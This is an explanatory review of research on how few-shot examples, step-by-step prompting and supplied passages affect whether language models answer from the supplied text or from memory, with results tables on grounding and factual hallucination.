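# Chain-of-thought prompting, recalled knowledge and supplied input: effects on grounding and factual hallucination

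## What do recalled knowledge, supplied input and chain-of-thought prompting mean?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its answer to a factual question can draw on recalled knowledge, which is what the network retained from its training text, and on supplied input, which is what the prompt contains, such as a pasted article or web search results. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The technique began with word problems and puzzles, but the steps usually contain factual statements too, and those statements affect the answer. They may help the model recall something it would otherwise miss, but they may also be false.

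### How a model produces an answer

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, called the context, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. The software running the model picks one token, often at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the context and runs the model again. This repeats until the answer is complete.

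Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, take the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The context is the question plus "A:", which signals that an answer is due. "Charles" should get a high probability as the next token, and with "Charles" in place "Darwin" should come out on top. The probability of the full answer is a product:

P(Charles Darwin | question) = P(Charles | question) × P(Darwin | question, Charles)

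In the second factor, the context already includes a word that the model produced. If the model had sampled "Alfred" instead, it would probably have continued with "Russel Wallace", which is the wrong answer. Chat systems insert markers between the user's text and the model's, but both enter the calculation in the same way.

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a prompt changes only the context and the resulting activity in the network. So if a model gives different answers to two wordings of a question, the difference comes from the context or random sampling, not from a change in its stored knowledge.

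### Recalled and supplied knowledge

Parametric knowledge is what a model learns in training and encodes in its weights, or parameters, as Augenstein (2025) describes it in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. Contextual knowledge is information supplied in the prompt, which can be a passage, a document fetched by a search tool, or something the user asserts.

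Recalled knowledge and supplied input are harder to tell apart in practice. Methods that trace an answer to particular neurons or training examples require a lot of computation and full access to the model, so many studies infer the source from the model's output. In *Lost-in-the-Later*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2025) count a statement as contextual if the supplied text entails it and as parametric if it does not. This method is workable but coarse. The parametric class includes new inferences and fabrications as well as memorised facts, so not all of it is really knowledge. A statement found in both the supplied text and the model's memory counts as contextual, even if the model recalled it from memory.

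Test designers can control a model's sources through the prompt. A closed-book question comes with no documents and no search, so the model has to answer from memory. An open-book question comes with text, usually found by a retrieval system, that may contain the answer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, uses the terms this way. Questions also differ in how many stored facts they need. "Which city hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics?" is a single-hop question because one fact answers it. "Which river runs through the city that hosted the 2024 Summer Olympics?" needs two facts, one after the other.

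When a supplied passage agrees with the model's memory, the answer looks the same whichever source it came from. Researchers therefore use knowledge conflicts, where the supplied text contradicts what the model would answer from memory. To create them, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, first ask the model for about fifty words on a person or concept, without giving it any documents, and treat the reply as the model's parametric knowledge. Then they change a detail in the reply, for example by replacing one person's name with another's throughout, and put the altered passage into a new prompt.

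The first step is necessary because the conflict is with the model's memory, which may be wrong. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 will tend to name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games, which conflicts with a correct newspaper article about Paris. Augenstein calls this a context-memory conflict and separates it from an intra-memory conflict, in which the training text contained contradictory versions of the same fact. In that case, the model may have no settled answer for a passage to contradict. Augenstein expects intra-memory conflicts mainly with facts that change over time or that people dispute.

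### Few-shot examples, chains of thought and thinking modes

In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains a few worked examples before the real question. Brown and colleagues typically use between 10 and 100, without updating the model's weights. A prompt with a single example is one-shot, and a prompt with only an instruction is zero-shot. The examples are supplied input, but they are not usually evidence, because they answer other questions.

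Chain-of-thought prompting started as a change to the examples in few-shot prompts. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added reasoning between each example's question and answer. One example asks how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys two cans of three. The ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought prompt first explains that two cans of three make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. Wei and colleagues showed that adding the reasoning improved the performance of sufficiently large models on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning tasks. Their baseline was a few-shot prompt without the reasoning, so both prompts had examples and only the reasoning steps differed.

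Chain-of-thought prompting can also work without examples. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) uses only the cue "Let's think step by step", placed where the answer would begin. The method runs the model twice. The first run produces the reasoning. The second prompt consists of the original prompt, that reasoning and a closing phrase for the model to complete, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". Kojima and colleagues call this second prompt "self-augmented" because it includes the model's own earlier output.

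The same thing happens, less visibly, whenever a model reasons and then answers in a single response. The text between the question and the final answer is the reasoning trace. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) describes this process in two steps. Given a question *x*, the model first samples a trace *c* from P(*c* | *x*), and then samples an answer *y* from P(*y* | *x*, *c*).

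When the trace states a fact that the user never mentioned, that fact is parametric knowledge by origin, because it came from the weights. But it is part of the context for every later token, just as a pasted passage would be. In an example from *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), the model is asked for the tenth king of Nepal and lists the kings in its trace before answering. The names are recalled knowledge, and they are also available as input to the final answer. The two sources therefore become harder to separate as soon as a model writes anything down. Comparing only the final answer with the user's text can show whether the information was in the prompt, but not whether an answer came straight from the weights or passed through the trace first.

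Reasoning models write a long trace before answering by default, because their developers trained them to. In some of them, which Gekhman and colleagues call hybrid models, a control token or an instruction can switch this thinking mode on or off. With it off, the model answers directly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B both work this way. Both modes use the same weights, so researchers can compare them while holding parametric knowledge constant. Comparing a reasoning model with a different model that does not reason lacks this control. Thinking mode is also separate from the step-by-step cue, which Ma and Hewitt add to the prompts of models that already reason by default.

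### Two errors called hallucination

"Hallucination" can refer to either of two errors. The first is a false claim about the world. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense, for "confident, plausible falsehoods". The second is a claim that the supplied text does not support, whether or not the claim is true. This sense comes from work on summarisation. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts any part of a summary as hallucinated if the input document does not support it.

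*HalluLens*, a hallucination benchmark (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), includes an example that separates factual accuracy from support in the supplied input. The prompt contains a document saying that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place in Cape Town. The user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers "Paris". Bang and colleagues class this answer as a hallucination because the document doesn't support it, even though it is true. "Cape Town" would have been false but fully supported. Which answer a reader needs depends on whether they want to know what the document says or where the Games were held.

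Grounding is the degree to which the supplied text supports an answer, regardless of whether that text is true. A factual hallucination is a false statement about the world presented as fact. In the older literature, Maynez and colleagues give "factual hallucination" nearly the opposite meaning, using it for correct information that is missing from the document. Their example is a summary of an article about the London mayoral election that correctly gives the year as 2016, although the article never mentions it.

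A third standard for judging a model's output is its training data. Bang and colleagues argue that judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, whereas hallucination can be judged against what the model had access to, either in training or in the prompt. By that standard, a model that still names Tokyo as the latest Olympic host is out of date and wrong but does not hallucinate. However, few people can search a model's training data, and Bang and colleagues themselves build test questions from Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced models have trained on it. Researchers still use the term "hallucination" differently. In 2026, *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* also kept hallucination and factuality apart, while Kalai and colleagues defined hallucinations as falsehoods.

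A model can avoid giving a false answer by not answering. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, defines it as refusing to answer a query. Abstention can be complete, as in "I don't know", or partial, as when a model says it cannot answer but then offers a guess. The survey gives three grounds for abstaining: the question has no clear answer, the model's confidence is too low, or answering would go against human values such as safety. Only low confidence bears directly on what a model can recall. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking a model for Kalai's birthday and telling it to reply only if it knew. The model should have abstained, but in three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

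Abstention also complicates scoring. Suppose a model answers 45 of 100 closed-book questions correctly and 15 wrongly, and abstains on the other 40. Its accuracy is 45%, and its hallucination rate, the share of all questions it answers wrongly, is 15%. If it guessed on those 40 and got 10 right, its accuracy would rise to 55% and its hallucination rate to 45%, with no change in its stored knowledge. Some studies divide by the number of questions attempted, which would make the original hallucination rate 25% instead of 15%, so rates from different papers are not always comparable.

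### One question under four prompts

For a model whose training text covers the 2024 Games, the Olympic question can show where an answer might come from under each kind of prompt.

When the model is given only the question, its context contains nothing about the host city. If it answers "Paris", the information came from its weights. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the weights may lack the fact or the model may have failed to recall it.

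If the prompt also includes the Cape Town document, an answer of "Cape Town" almost certainly comes from the passage, since hardly any training text would suggest it, and an answer of "Paris" comes from memory. The model could also report both cities and say which came from the document and which from memory. Wang and colleagues say models should do this so that the user can decide which to believe.

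A few-shot prompt might instead begin with two solved examples: London for the 2012 Games and Rio de Janeiro for 2016. Neither contains the answer, so the model still has to recall "Paris" from its weights. The examples show that the reply should be only the name of a city. They also put two other host cities into the context, so a model that wrongly answered "London" might have copied it from there, even though it wasn't offered as evidence. If each example came with its own passage, and the answer always followed the passage even when the passage was false, the examples would also show which source to use.

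The last case adds "Let's think step by step" to the bare question. In its trace, the model might recall from its weights that Tokyo hosted the 2020 Games a year late and that Paris hosted the next ones in 2024. But "Paris" is then already in the context when the model writes its final answer, so the last step may be little more than copying. If the trace had named Los Angeles, the same copying would have produced a false answer. With the Cape Town document in the prompt as well, the model could quote the document, recall Paris or compare the two in its trace, and it is not obvious in advance whether this would bring the final answer closer to the document or move it further away.

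## How do few-shot examples change which source a model uses?

Worked examples can show a model what form the answer should take, which source to use and which task to perform. A list of countries, each followed by its capital, shows the model that it should name capitals. Examples can also supply facts that the model never learned in training. Adding examples usually changes several of these things at once, so a rise in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the model has started to rely on the supplied text.

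### What an example can show

Suppose each example in a reading task has a passage, a question and an answer. In an ordinary example, the passage says that London hosted the 2012 Olympics and the answer is "London". A model could reach that answer by reading or by recall, so the example favors neither. In a counterfactual example, an altered passage says that Lisbon hosted the Games, and the model can reach the answer, "Lisbon", only by reading.

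Examples may also contain reasoning, with steps that demonstrate quoting ("The passage says that Lisbon hosted the Games") or recall, even with a passage present ("London won the vote in 2005, so it hosted the Games"). A model might well imitate the kind of step it sees, but this needs its own test, since examples with invalid reasoning can still raise scores. The two main experiments on examples and knowledge conflicts, by Zhou and colleagues and by Kortukov and colleagues, used examples that show only answers.

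Examples that carry new facts can strongly affect a model's answers. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave four open models two tasks that memory can't solve. In one, "blimontar glemorax" means "red hat". In the other, the model has to work out which arithmetic operation the examples use. Making a single example follow a different rule lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, and by as much as 58 on the arithmetic task. When Qwen3-4B switched from a right to a wrong answer on that task, the new answer followed the altered example 81% of the time. However, the conflict in this study is between examples and doesn't involve memory.

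### Counterfactual examples and opinion-based wording

Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, looked for prompts that make a model follow a passage when its memory disagrees. They used three datasets, covering reading comprehension and relation extraction, which means deciding how two things named in a text are related. One of their measures considers only the answers that match either the model's memory or the altered passage:

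memorisation ratio = answers from memory / (answers from memory + answers from the passage)

They tested GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries with Wikipedia passages. With a basic prompt, the results were:

| Examples in the prompt | Memorisation ratio | Exact match with the passage's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 6.2% |
| Ordinary | 53.3% | 35.1% |
| Counterfactual | 7.0% | 80.2% |

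Ordinary examples made the model more likely to give its memorised answer, yet its exact-match score rose almost sixfold. Exact match counts an answer as correct only if it has the expected wording. Without examples, the model probably took many answers from the passage but phrased them differently, for instance as full sentences. The ordinary examples fixed the wording without making the model rely more on the passage, so anyone looking only at exact match would have wrongly concluded that they improved grounding.

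The memorisation ratio leaves out answers that match neither source, so some of its rise from 35.2% to 53.3% could reflect a change in which answers it counts. Its fall to 7.0% with counterfactual examples is much harder to explain this way, especially as exact match also rose to 80.2%.

Opinion-based wording, which works without examples, presents the passage as a narrator's statement and asks for the narrator's opinion. For the Olympic question, the prompt might say that, according to Bob, Cape Town hosted the 2024 Games, then ask where Bob thinks they took place. The model has no memory of Bob's opinions, so only the passage can supply the answer. Zhou and colleagues found opinion-based prompts and counterfactual examples the most effective of the methods they tried. Neither method requires further training. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) later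 used counterfactual passages as training data instead.

### Ordinary examples with real documents

Altered passages can be odd. In one from earlier research, the British fashion designer Mary Quant guards the gates of heaven. Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, used unaltered documents. They first asked the model each question without a document to test its memory, and kept the questions where its answer was wrong and contradicted the document. Then they asked those questions again with the document in the prompt. According to one document, Nikola Tesla caught cholera in 1873, but the model had answered malaria.

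Without examples, the models rarely kept their wrong memorised answers. Llama2-7B did so in 1.6% of cases on average, and Mixtral-8x7B in 2.2%. They did so more often when the document also mentioned the wrong answer, an effect Kortukov and colleagues call parametric bias. In one case, the model had answered Beyoncé from memory, and the document names Coldplay as the headliner of a Super Bowl halftime show and Beyoncé as a guest. To test the effect, the researchers added the memorised answer after the document, labelled "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, this raised the share of memorised answers that Llama2-7B kept from 1.4% to 12.5%.

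In an appendix, they put worked examples in the prompt. The Llama 2 models got two or five, depending on the dataset, and the two Mistral models got eight. The share of questions answered correctly from the document changed as follows, in per cent, without examples → with examples:

| Dataset | Llama2-7B | Llama2-70B | Mistral-7B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79.6 → 82.0 | 80.1 → 84.2 | 79.4 → 85.8 | 76.9 → 84.8 |
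| SQuAD | 90.3 → 92.6 | 93.3 → 95.6 | 85.3 → 93.8 | 88.9 → 95.5 |
| NewsQA | 72.0 → 73.0 | 72.9 → 75.6 | 68.1 → 74.5 | 72.7 → 74.8 |
| TriviaQA | 79.3 → 79.8 | 65.3 → 76.5 | 78.6 → 81.0 | 74.3 → 75.5 |
| SearchQA | 61.5 → 55.6 | 65.8 → 70.1 | 59.9 → 74.0 | 69.5 → 70.7 |
| HotpotQA | 79.6 → 84.1 | 87.0 → 89.7 | 78.5 → 86.2 | 82.3 → 86.6 |

Over the same questions, the share on which the model kept its wrong memorised answer changed like this:

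| Dataset | Llama2-7B | Llama2-70B | Mistral-7B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1.4 → 1.8 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 0.4 → 1.0 | 1.7 → 2.7 |
| SQuAD | 0.4 → 0.3 | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.1 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.1 |
| NewsQA | 0.8 → 0.3 | 1.0 → 0.8 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 0.5 → 0.8 |
| TriviaQA | 3.4 → 3.8 | 4.0 → 6.1 | 3.3 → 4.1 | 6.2 → 8.5 |
| SearchQA | 2.2 → 3.8 | 4.1 → 8.9 | 0.7 → 3.8 | 3.4 → 7.4 |
| HotpotQA | 1.3 → 1.2 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.6 → 0.8 | 1.2 → 1.2 |

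(For Llama2-70B on Natural Questions, the paper prints 84.2 and 2.0 both without and with examples, which would mean no change. Its "Unrelated text" experiment implies different starting values, 80.1 and 1.7, and the tables above use those.)

By these figures, correct answers increased in all of the 24 combinations except Llama2-7B on SearchQA. However, every model also kept more of its wrong memorised answers on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SearchQA. Parametric bias is measured as the extra chance of keeping a wrong answer when the document mentions it. On SearchQA, it roughly doubled for the two largest models, from 9.5 to 20.8 points for Llama2-70B and from 9.5 to 18.2 for Mixtral. The pattern was less clear for Llama2-7B, whose bias fell on three datasets and rose on the other three.

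Correct answers and kept mistakes could both increase because there were fewer answers that the model changed after seeing the document but that were scored as wrong. For Mixtral on Natural Questions, these fell from 21.4% of answers to 12.4%. Kortukov and colleagues had inspected 100 of these errors from the run without examples, and 42 were simply in the wrong format. At that rate, format errors would make up about 9 of the 21.4 percentage points, which matches the size of the fall. They did not inspect the errors again after adding examples, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is what we would expect if the examples mainly taught the model how to write its answer.

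Format may also have affected the count of kept mistakes. To count as kept, an answer had to match the model's earlier answer exactly, and the researchers had used examples to get that earlier answer in the right format. If a model repeated the same mistake in a longer sentence, the scoring put it in the other group. Examples that shorten answers could therefore raise the number of kept mistakes without making the model any more likely to repeat them. The safer conclusion is that ordinary examples did not eliminate the model's tendency to answer from memory, though it is less certain how much they strengthened it.

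Fine-tuning, which changes the weights, had more effect. Kortukov and colleagues trained Llama2-7B on at least 10,000 examples from each dataset, and the bias shrank on all six but did not disappear.

### Do models learn from examples or recognise the task?

One explanation for these results is that examples mostly help a model recognise a task it can already do. The main evidence comes from classification, where the model picks a label such as "positive" or "negative" for each text. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave six language models, with up to 175 billion parameters, 16 examples with randomly chosen labels, so a glowing film review might be marked "negative". Performance was only 0 to 5 points lower than with correct labels. Compared with this random-label result, performance fell by another 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring method when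 random English words replaced the labels, and by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups when unrelated sentences replaced the texts. The models seemed to need the possible labels and the right kind of text, but not correct pairings, which they could largely supply from training.

Flipped labels, unlike random ones, give the model an alternative rule to follow, because every positive review is marked "negative" and every negative one "positive". In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), flipping all the labels cut the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 90.3% to 22.5%. The scoring still used the normal labels, so a result far below 50% means that the model followed the reversed examples. The original GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but Flan-PaLM, a version trained to follow instructions, did no worse than guessing. Kossen,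 Gal and Rainforth (2023) likewise found in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* that flipped labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models perform significantly worse.

Experiments on newer models have given mixed results. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight flipped examples. On two sentiment datasets, its accuracy fell from above 90% to 47% and 48%. The model had stopped applying the normal labels reliably, but it had not switched to the flipped ones. This may be partly because it saw fewer examples than the models in the 2023 experiment, which were given 16 per label. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, tested models of about one billion parameters and found, contrary to Min and colleagues, that performance varied considerably with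 the share of correct labels. When they switched the labels consistently and scored the models against the switched labels, every model did better with examples than without, which suggests that even small models can learn part of a new rule.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows how far the labels alone can change an answer. Six models of up to 8 billion parameters classified descriptions as fitting a dog or a cat. When all eight examples had the label "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% with a balanced set of examples. With nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", the four models tested gave "dog" a probability below 0.2%. They treated the labels in the prompt as the only possible answers. In Llama-3.2-1B, the middle layers almost always favoured the correct answer, but later layers replaced it.

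In the same paper, Liu distinguishes copying the form of an answer from copying its content. After examples labelled "very positive" or "very negative", the models nearly always began with "very", even when the examples were split evenly between the two labels. When every example had the same label, they usually copied the second word too. A model can therefore copy the format of the examples without copying their specific answers.

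### Heads that copy and heads that encode a task

Researchers have looked for these effects in the model's attention heads, the components that pass information from earlier tokens to the current one. Induction heads copy patterns. If "Charles Darwin" appears earlier in the prompt and "Charles" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and makes "Darwin" more likely. Function-vector heads produce a compact representation of the task, such as "give the capital of this country". Adding that representation to the model's activations can make the model perform the task without usable examples.

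To identify function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced the output of a single head with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much this helped:

function-vector score = P(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

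Yin and Steinhardt next disabled different groups of heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Disabling function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy much more than disabling induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. Because some heads score highly on both measures, they also tried disabling only induction heads that were not among the top function-vector heads. In models above 1 billion parameters, this reduced accuracy about as much as disabling random heads.

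Earlier studies had given induction heads a larger role in few-shot learning. Some had not allowed for heads that act as both induction heads and function-vector heads, and some had looked only at small models. The most important difference was that they compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text and the 50th, which is a different ability from solving a task from examples. The two kinds of head are still related, since many function-vector heads behaved like induction heads earlier in training.

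If examples work mainly by activating a code for the task, they should help most when the model already has the answer in memory. Wang, Tse and Zhu found some support for this when they compared 17 recall tasks, such as matching countries to capitals, with 16 tasks that require reading a text, such as judging its sentiment. Function-vector heads mattered more for recall, and in most models the top heads for the two kinds of task overlapped little. An example that shows only a question and its answer may therefore work partly by cueing the model to recall something from memory, which would fit GPT-3.5's higher memorisation ratio with ordinary examples. This is still a conjecture, because none of the reading tasks used a passage that conflicted with the model's memory, and other researchers attribute the outcome of such conflicts to separate memory heads and context heads.

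### When examples move a model toward the text

The clearest evidence that examples can change which source a model uses comes from Zhou and colleagues' experiment, which compared two kinds of example. Both showed the answer format, but the memorisation ratio was 53.3% when the model could also have answered the examples from memory and 7.0% when it could not. Examples therefore seem to move a model toward the text when the text and memory disagree and the answer follows the text. When text and memory agree, examples may teach only the format, and accuracy can improve while the model relies on memory as much as before.

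It is less clear how well this works outside the test. The test passages were altered in the same way as the example passages, so the model may have learned a narrow habit, such as copying the most suitable name. That habit is riskier with real documents, which often mention old answers next to current ones. For questions whose answers change over time, Kortukov and colleagues found the model's remembered answer on the source web page in 23% to 34% of cases, and it was wrong in roughly half of these. They did not try counterfactual examples on such documents. The size of these effects could also be quite different in today's leading models, because GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are several generations old and the newer experiments with flipped or uniform labels used models of at most 12 billion parameters.

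Counterfactual examples also have a drawback for anyone who wants the truth and not just what the document says. After seeing them, a model is more likely to answer "Cape Town" when a document wrongly gives that answer, even if it would have answered "Paris" from memory.

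## Does step-by-step reasoning make a model follow supplied text more or less?

Step-by-step reasoning can do either. It usually helps a model find and combine information in a long text, but in open-ended answers, reasoning models have added more material from memory than ordinary models. Some of the studies seem to contradict each other only because they measured different things. It is less clear whether reasoning makes a model more likely to accept a passage that contradicts its memory, because the experiments below do not isolate that effect.

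### Two ways to measure the use of a passage

The experiments on few-shot examples mostly used questions with short answers, which match either the passage or the model's memory. Tao and colleagues studied longer answers, which can mix the two. They gave six models up to 50 sentences from a Wikipedia article and asked, "With this information, tell me about [Topic]." GPT-4o then split each answer into single claims, and a smaller model judged whether the passage supported each one. Their main measure is the share of the answer that comes from the passage:

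contextual-knowledge score = 100 × claims supported by the passage / all claims in the answer

A second measure, context recall, is about how much of the passage reaches the answer. Tao and colleagues calculate it separately for each part of the passage:

context recall = claims supported by that part / sentences in that part

Suppose a passage has 20 sentences, five in each quarter, and a model's answer makes 10 claims. The passage supports seven of them, each with a different sentence: four in the first quarter, two in the second, one in the third and none in the last. The contextual-knowledge score is 100 × 7/10 = 70. Recall is 80% for the first quarter, 40% for the second, 20% for the third and zero for the last, or 7/20 (35%) for the whole passage.

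If the model then added five true facts from memory, its score would drop to 100 × 7/15, or about 47. Recall would still be 35%, because the answer would contain the same amount of the passage.

To check their method, Tao and colleagues built test answers with ten claims from the passage and five from unrelated topics. The correct score was 66.7, and the method gave 66.9 on average in English. This was a fairly easy test, since claims about unrelated topics look nothing like the passage, while a recalled fact about the same topic could resemble it closely.

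### Reasoning models add more of their own material

In one experiment, each model received 20 sentences on each of 20 topics. In the altered version, the researchers swapped names of people and places to make every sentence false. The contextual-knowledge scores in English were:

| Model | Type | True passage | Altered passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 72.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Ordinary | 76.3 | 65.0 |
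| Llama 3.2 90B | Ordinary | 76.3 | 66.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary | 73.1 | 68.3 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 49.6 | 46.3 |
| Qwen3 235B | Reasoning | 55.3 | 52.9 |

About half of o3's claims came from the passage, compared with nearly three quarters of GPT-4o's. This gap existed even when the passage was true, so reasoning models rejecting false information can't explain it. Altering the passage lowered the two reasoning models' scores by only about 3 points, much like GPT-4o's, while Gemini's fell by 11. When half the sentences were true and half false, o3 scored 54 to 56, higher than with an entirely true passage. With 20 topics, differences of a few points may mean little, but these results don't suggest that the reasoning models were especially resistant to false text.

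Longer answers are a more likely explanation. The question did not tell the models to use only the passage, so adding true facts from memory was reasonable. The researchers also allowed reasoning models 2,048 output tokens and the others 1,024. They found that claims from memory became more common toward the end of an answer, so a longer answer would tend to score lower even if its first half used the passage just as much. In the worked example, five extra facts lowered the score from 70 to 47. Tao and colleagues themselves suggest that long, step-by-step answers drift away from the input.

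The comparison also can't show that reasoning caused the difference, because GPT-4o and o3 are different models and may give different amounts of detail by default.

A low contextual-knowledge score does not mean that an answer is false. Tao and colleagues found that answers with higher scores contained more accurate claims, and they conclude that grounding reduces hallucination. But they checked accuracy against Wikipedia, which was also the source of the passages, so a claim copied from an unaltered passage was almost certain to be judged accurate.

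### A step-by-step prompt on the same model

Tao and colleagues also changed the prompt while keeping the model the same. This comes closer to isolating the effect of reasoning. The step-by-step prompt told the model to go through the passage, identify relevant information in each part and explain how it helped, then give a final response. Other prompts told the model to use only the passage, to draw on all parts of it evenly, or to do both. Llama 3.2 90B, with 50 sentences of context, had these contextual-knowledge scores:

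| Prompt | English | Spanish | Danish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.5 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| Use only the passage | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.7 |
| Use all parts evenly | 61.5 | 70.2 | 64.0 |
| Use only the passage, evenly | 78.7 | 79.0 | 77.5 |
| Step by step | 73.1 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Step by step, only the passage, evenly | 75.1 | 78.3 | 76.9 |

(The paper gives its last two rows the same label. By elimination, the first of them must be the plain step-by-step prompt.)

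Tao and colleagues write in their abstract that models use context less with chain-of-thought prompting. By the measure in this table, however, Llama used it more, scoring 3 to 6 points higher with the step-by-step prompt than with the original prompt in every language. But recall fell, meaning that the step-by-step answers covered substantially less of the passage than answers to any of the prompts without reasoning.

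Both results can be true because the step-by-step answers were shorter. Suppose the step-by-step version of the worked example makes four claims, three of them from the passage. Its score rises from 70 to 75, but it covers only three of the 20 sentences, so recall drops from 35% to 15%. The real answers shrank by a similar amount, with Llama's step-by-step answers in English roughly a quarter to a third as long as its ordinary ones.

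Tao and colleagues say recall was lower because the reasoning used up much of the token limit and because chain-of-thought prompting encourages the model to reflect beyond the passage. The second explanation is hard to reconcile with their scores, since more outside material should have lowered the share of the answer that came from the passage. The prompt also required a data format with separate fields for the reasoning and the answer, which alone may have encouraged a brief response. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the whole prompt, not of reasoning alone.

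The effect also depended on the starting prompt. When the prompt already told Llama to use only the passage and to use it evenly, adding the reasoning instruction lowered the score by 0.6 to 3.6 points. A direct instruction to stay within the passage worked better than asking the model to reason about it. Tao and colleagues write that adding the grounding instructions to the step-by-step prompt raised the score by 10 to 15 points, but their table shows a gain of only 2 to 4.

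All six models, including the reasoning models, used the beginning of the passage most and the end least, and asking for reasoning did not fix this. Tao and colleagues call the pattern "lost-in-the-later". Shuffling the sentences changed it only slightly, so it isn't simply due to Wikipedia articles putting important facts first. For Llama, the instruction to draw evenly on all parts of the passage did more to correct the imbalance.

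In a further test, Llama 3.2 90B summarised meeting transcripts and collections of tweets in exactly five sentences. Telling it to use only the supplied text, and to use it evenly, raised its contextual-knowledge score from 83.2 to 90.5 on the meetings and from 77.4 to 83.1 on the tweets. Because the number of sentences was the same, a difference in length is less likely to explain the gains. The test is evidence that the grounding instruction helps, but it does not show how reasoning affects summaries, because it included no reasoning models or step-by-step prompts.

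### Instructions that bring back memory

Relying only on the passage is a mistake when it doesn't contain everything the model needs. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested whether models still use what they know when a prompt supplies other information. They first checked that each model could recall a fact, then added text that complemented it, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. In their example of complementary text, the passage states that Z-man was born on Earth, and the question is about the shape of Z-man's birth planet. The model has to take the planet from the text and its shape from memory.

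The questions were multiple-choice, with "unknown" as an option. Cheng and colleagues tried increasingly forceful instructions:

- **Neutral** asks the model to combine the supplied information with its own knowledge.
- **Trust Yourself** tells it that the information is insufficient, or that it should prefer its own knowledge if the two conflict.
- **Speak Out Loud** tells it to write down its own knowledge about the question first. For conflicting text, it also repeats the instruction to prefer that knowledge.

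With the neutral instruction, supplied text often kept the models from using knowledge they had already shown. When the text was irrelevant, GPT-4o answered "unknown" to 50.4% of questions about facts it knew. Trust Yourself reduced this to 13.5%, and Speak Out Loud to 0.5%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 55.1%, 27.4% and 2.3%. Accuracy also rose, reaching about 80% for most models, which suggests that the drop in "unknown" answers was not just due to more guessing.

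Complementary text made most models less accurate on questions about invented biological species than they were with no text. Cheng and colleagues examined 200 cases in which Llama 3.1 70B had answered correctly without the text but failed with it. In 93.5% of them, the model relied on the text and the answer options, and even responded that it didn't have enough information. Without the text, it could sometimes infer a property of the species from its name, but it seems not to have attempted this when given the text.

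When the text contradicted a known fact, few models apart from OpenAI's o1 kept their own answer more than 10% of the time under the neutral instruction. The Trust Yourself instruction nearly doubled that share, and Speak Out Loud raised it further, but few models exceeded 60% on scientific or factual questions. Models kept commonsense answers more often, and they kept facts about popular subjects more often than facts about obscure ones. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B kept nearly 80% of their answers about the most popular subjects, almost twice the share for the least popular.

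None of this shows what happens when reasoning is switched on, because Cheng and colleagues used zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting in every condition. What they varied was what the models had to do in their reasoning. For conflicting text, Trust Yourself and Speak Out Loud both tell the model to prefer its own knowledge, so the main difference between them is that the second makes the model write that knowledge down. The further gain therefore suggests that writing down a recalled fact helps it compete with the passage. (How stating an answer first affects the competition inside the model is a separate question.)

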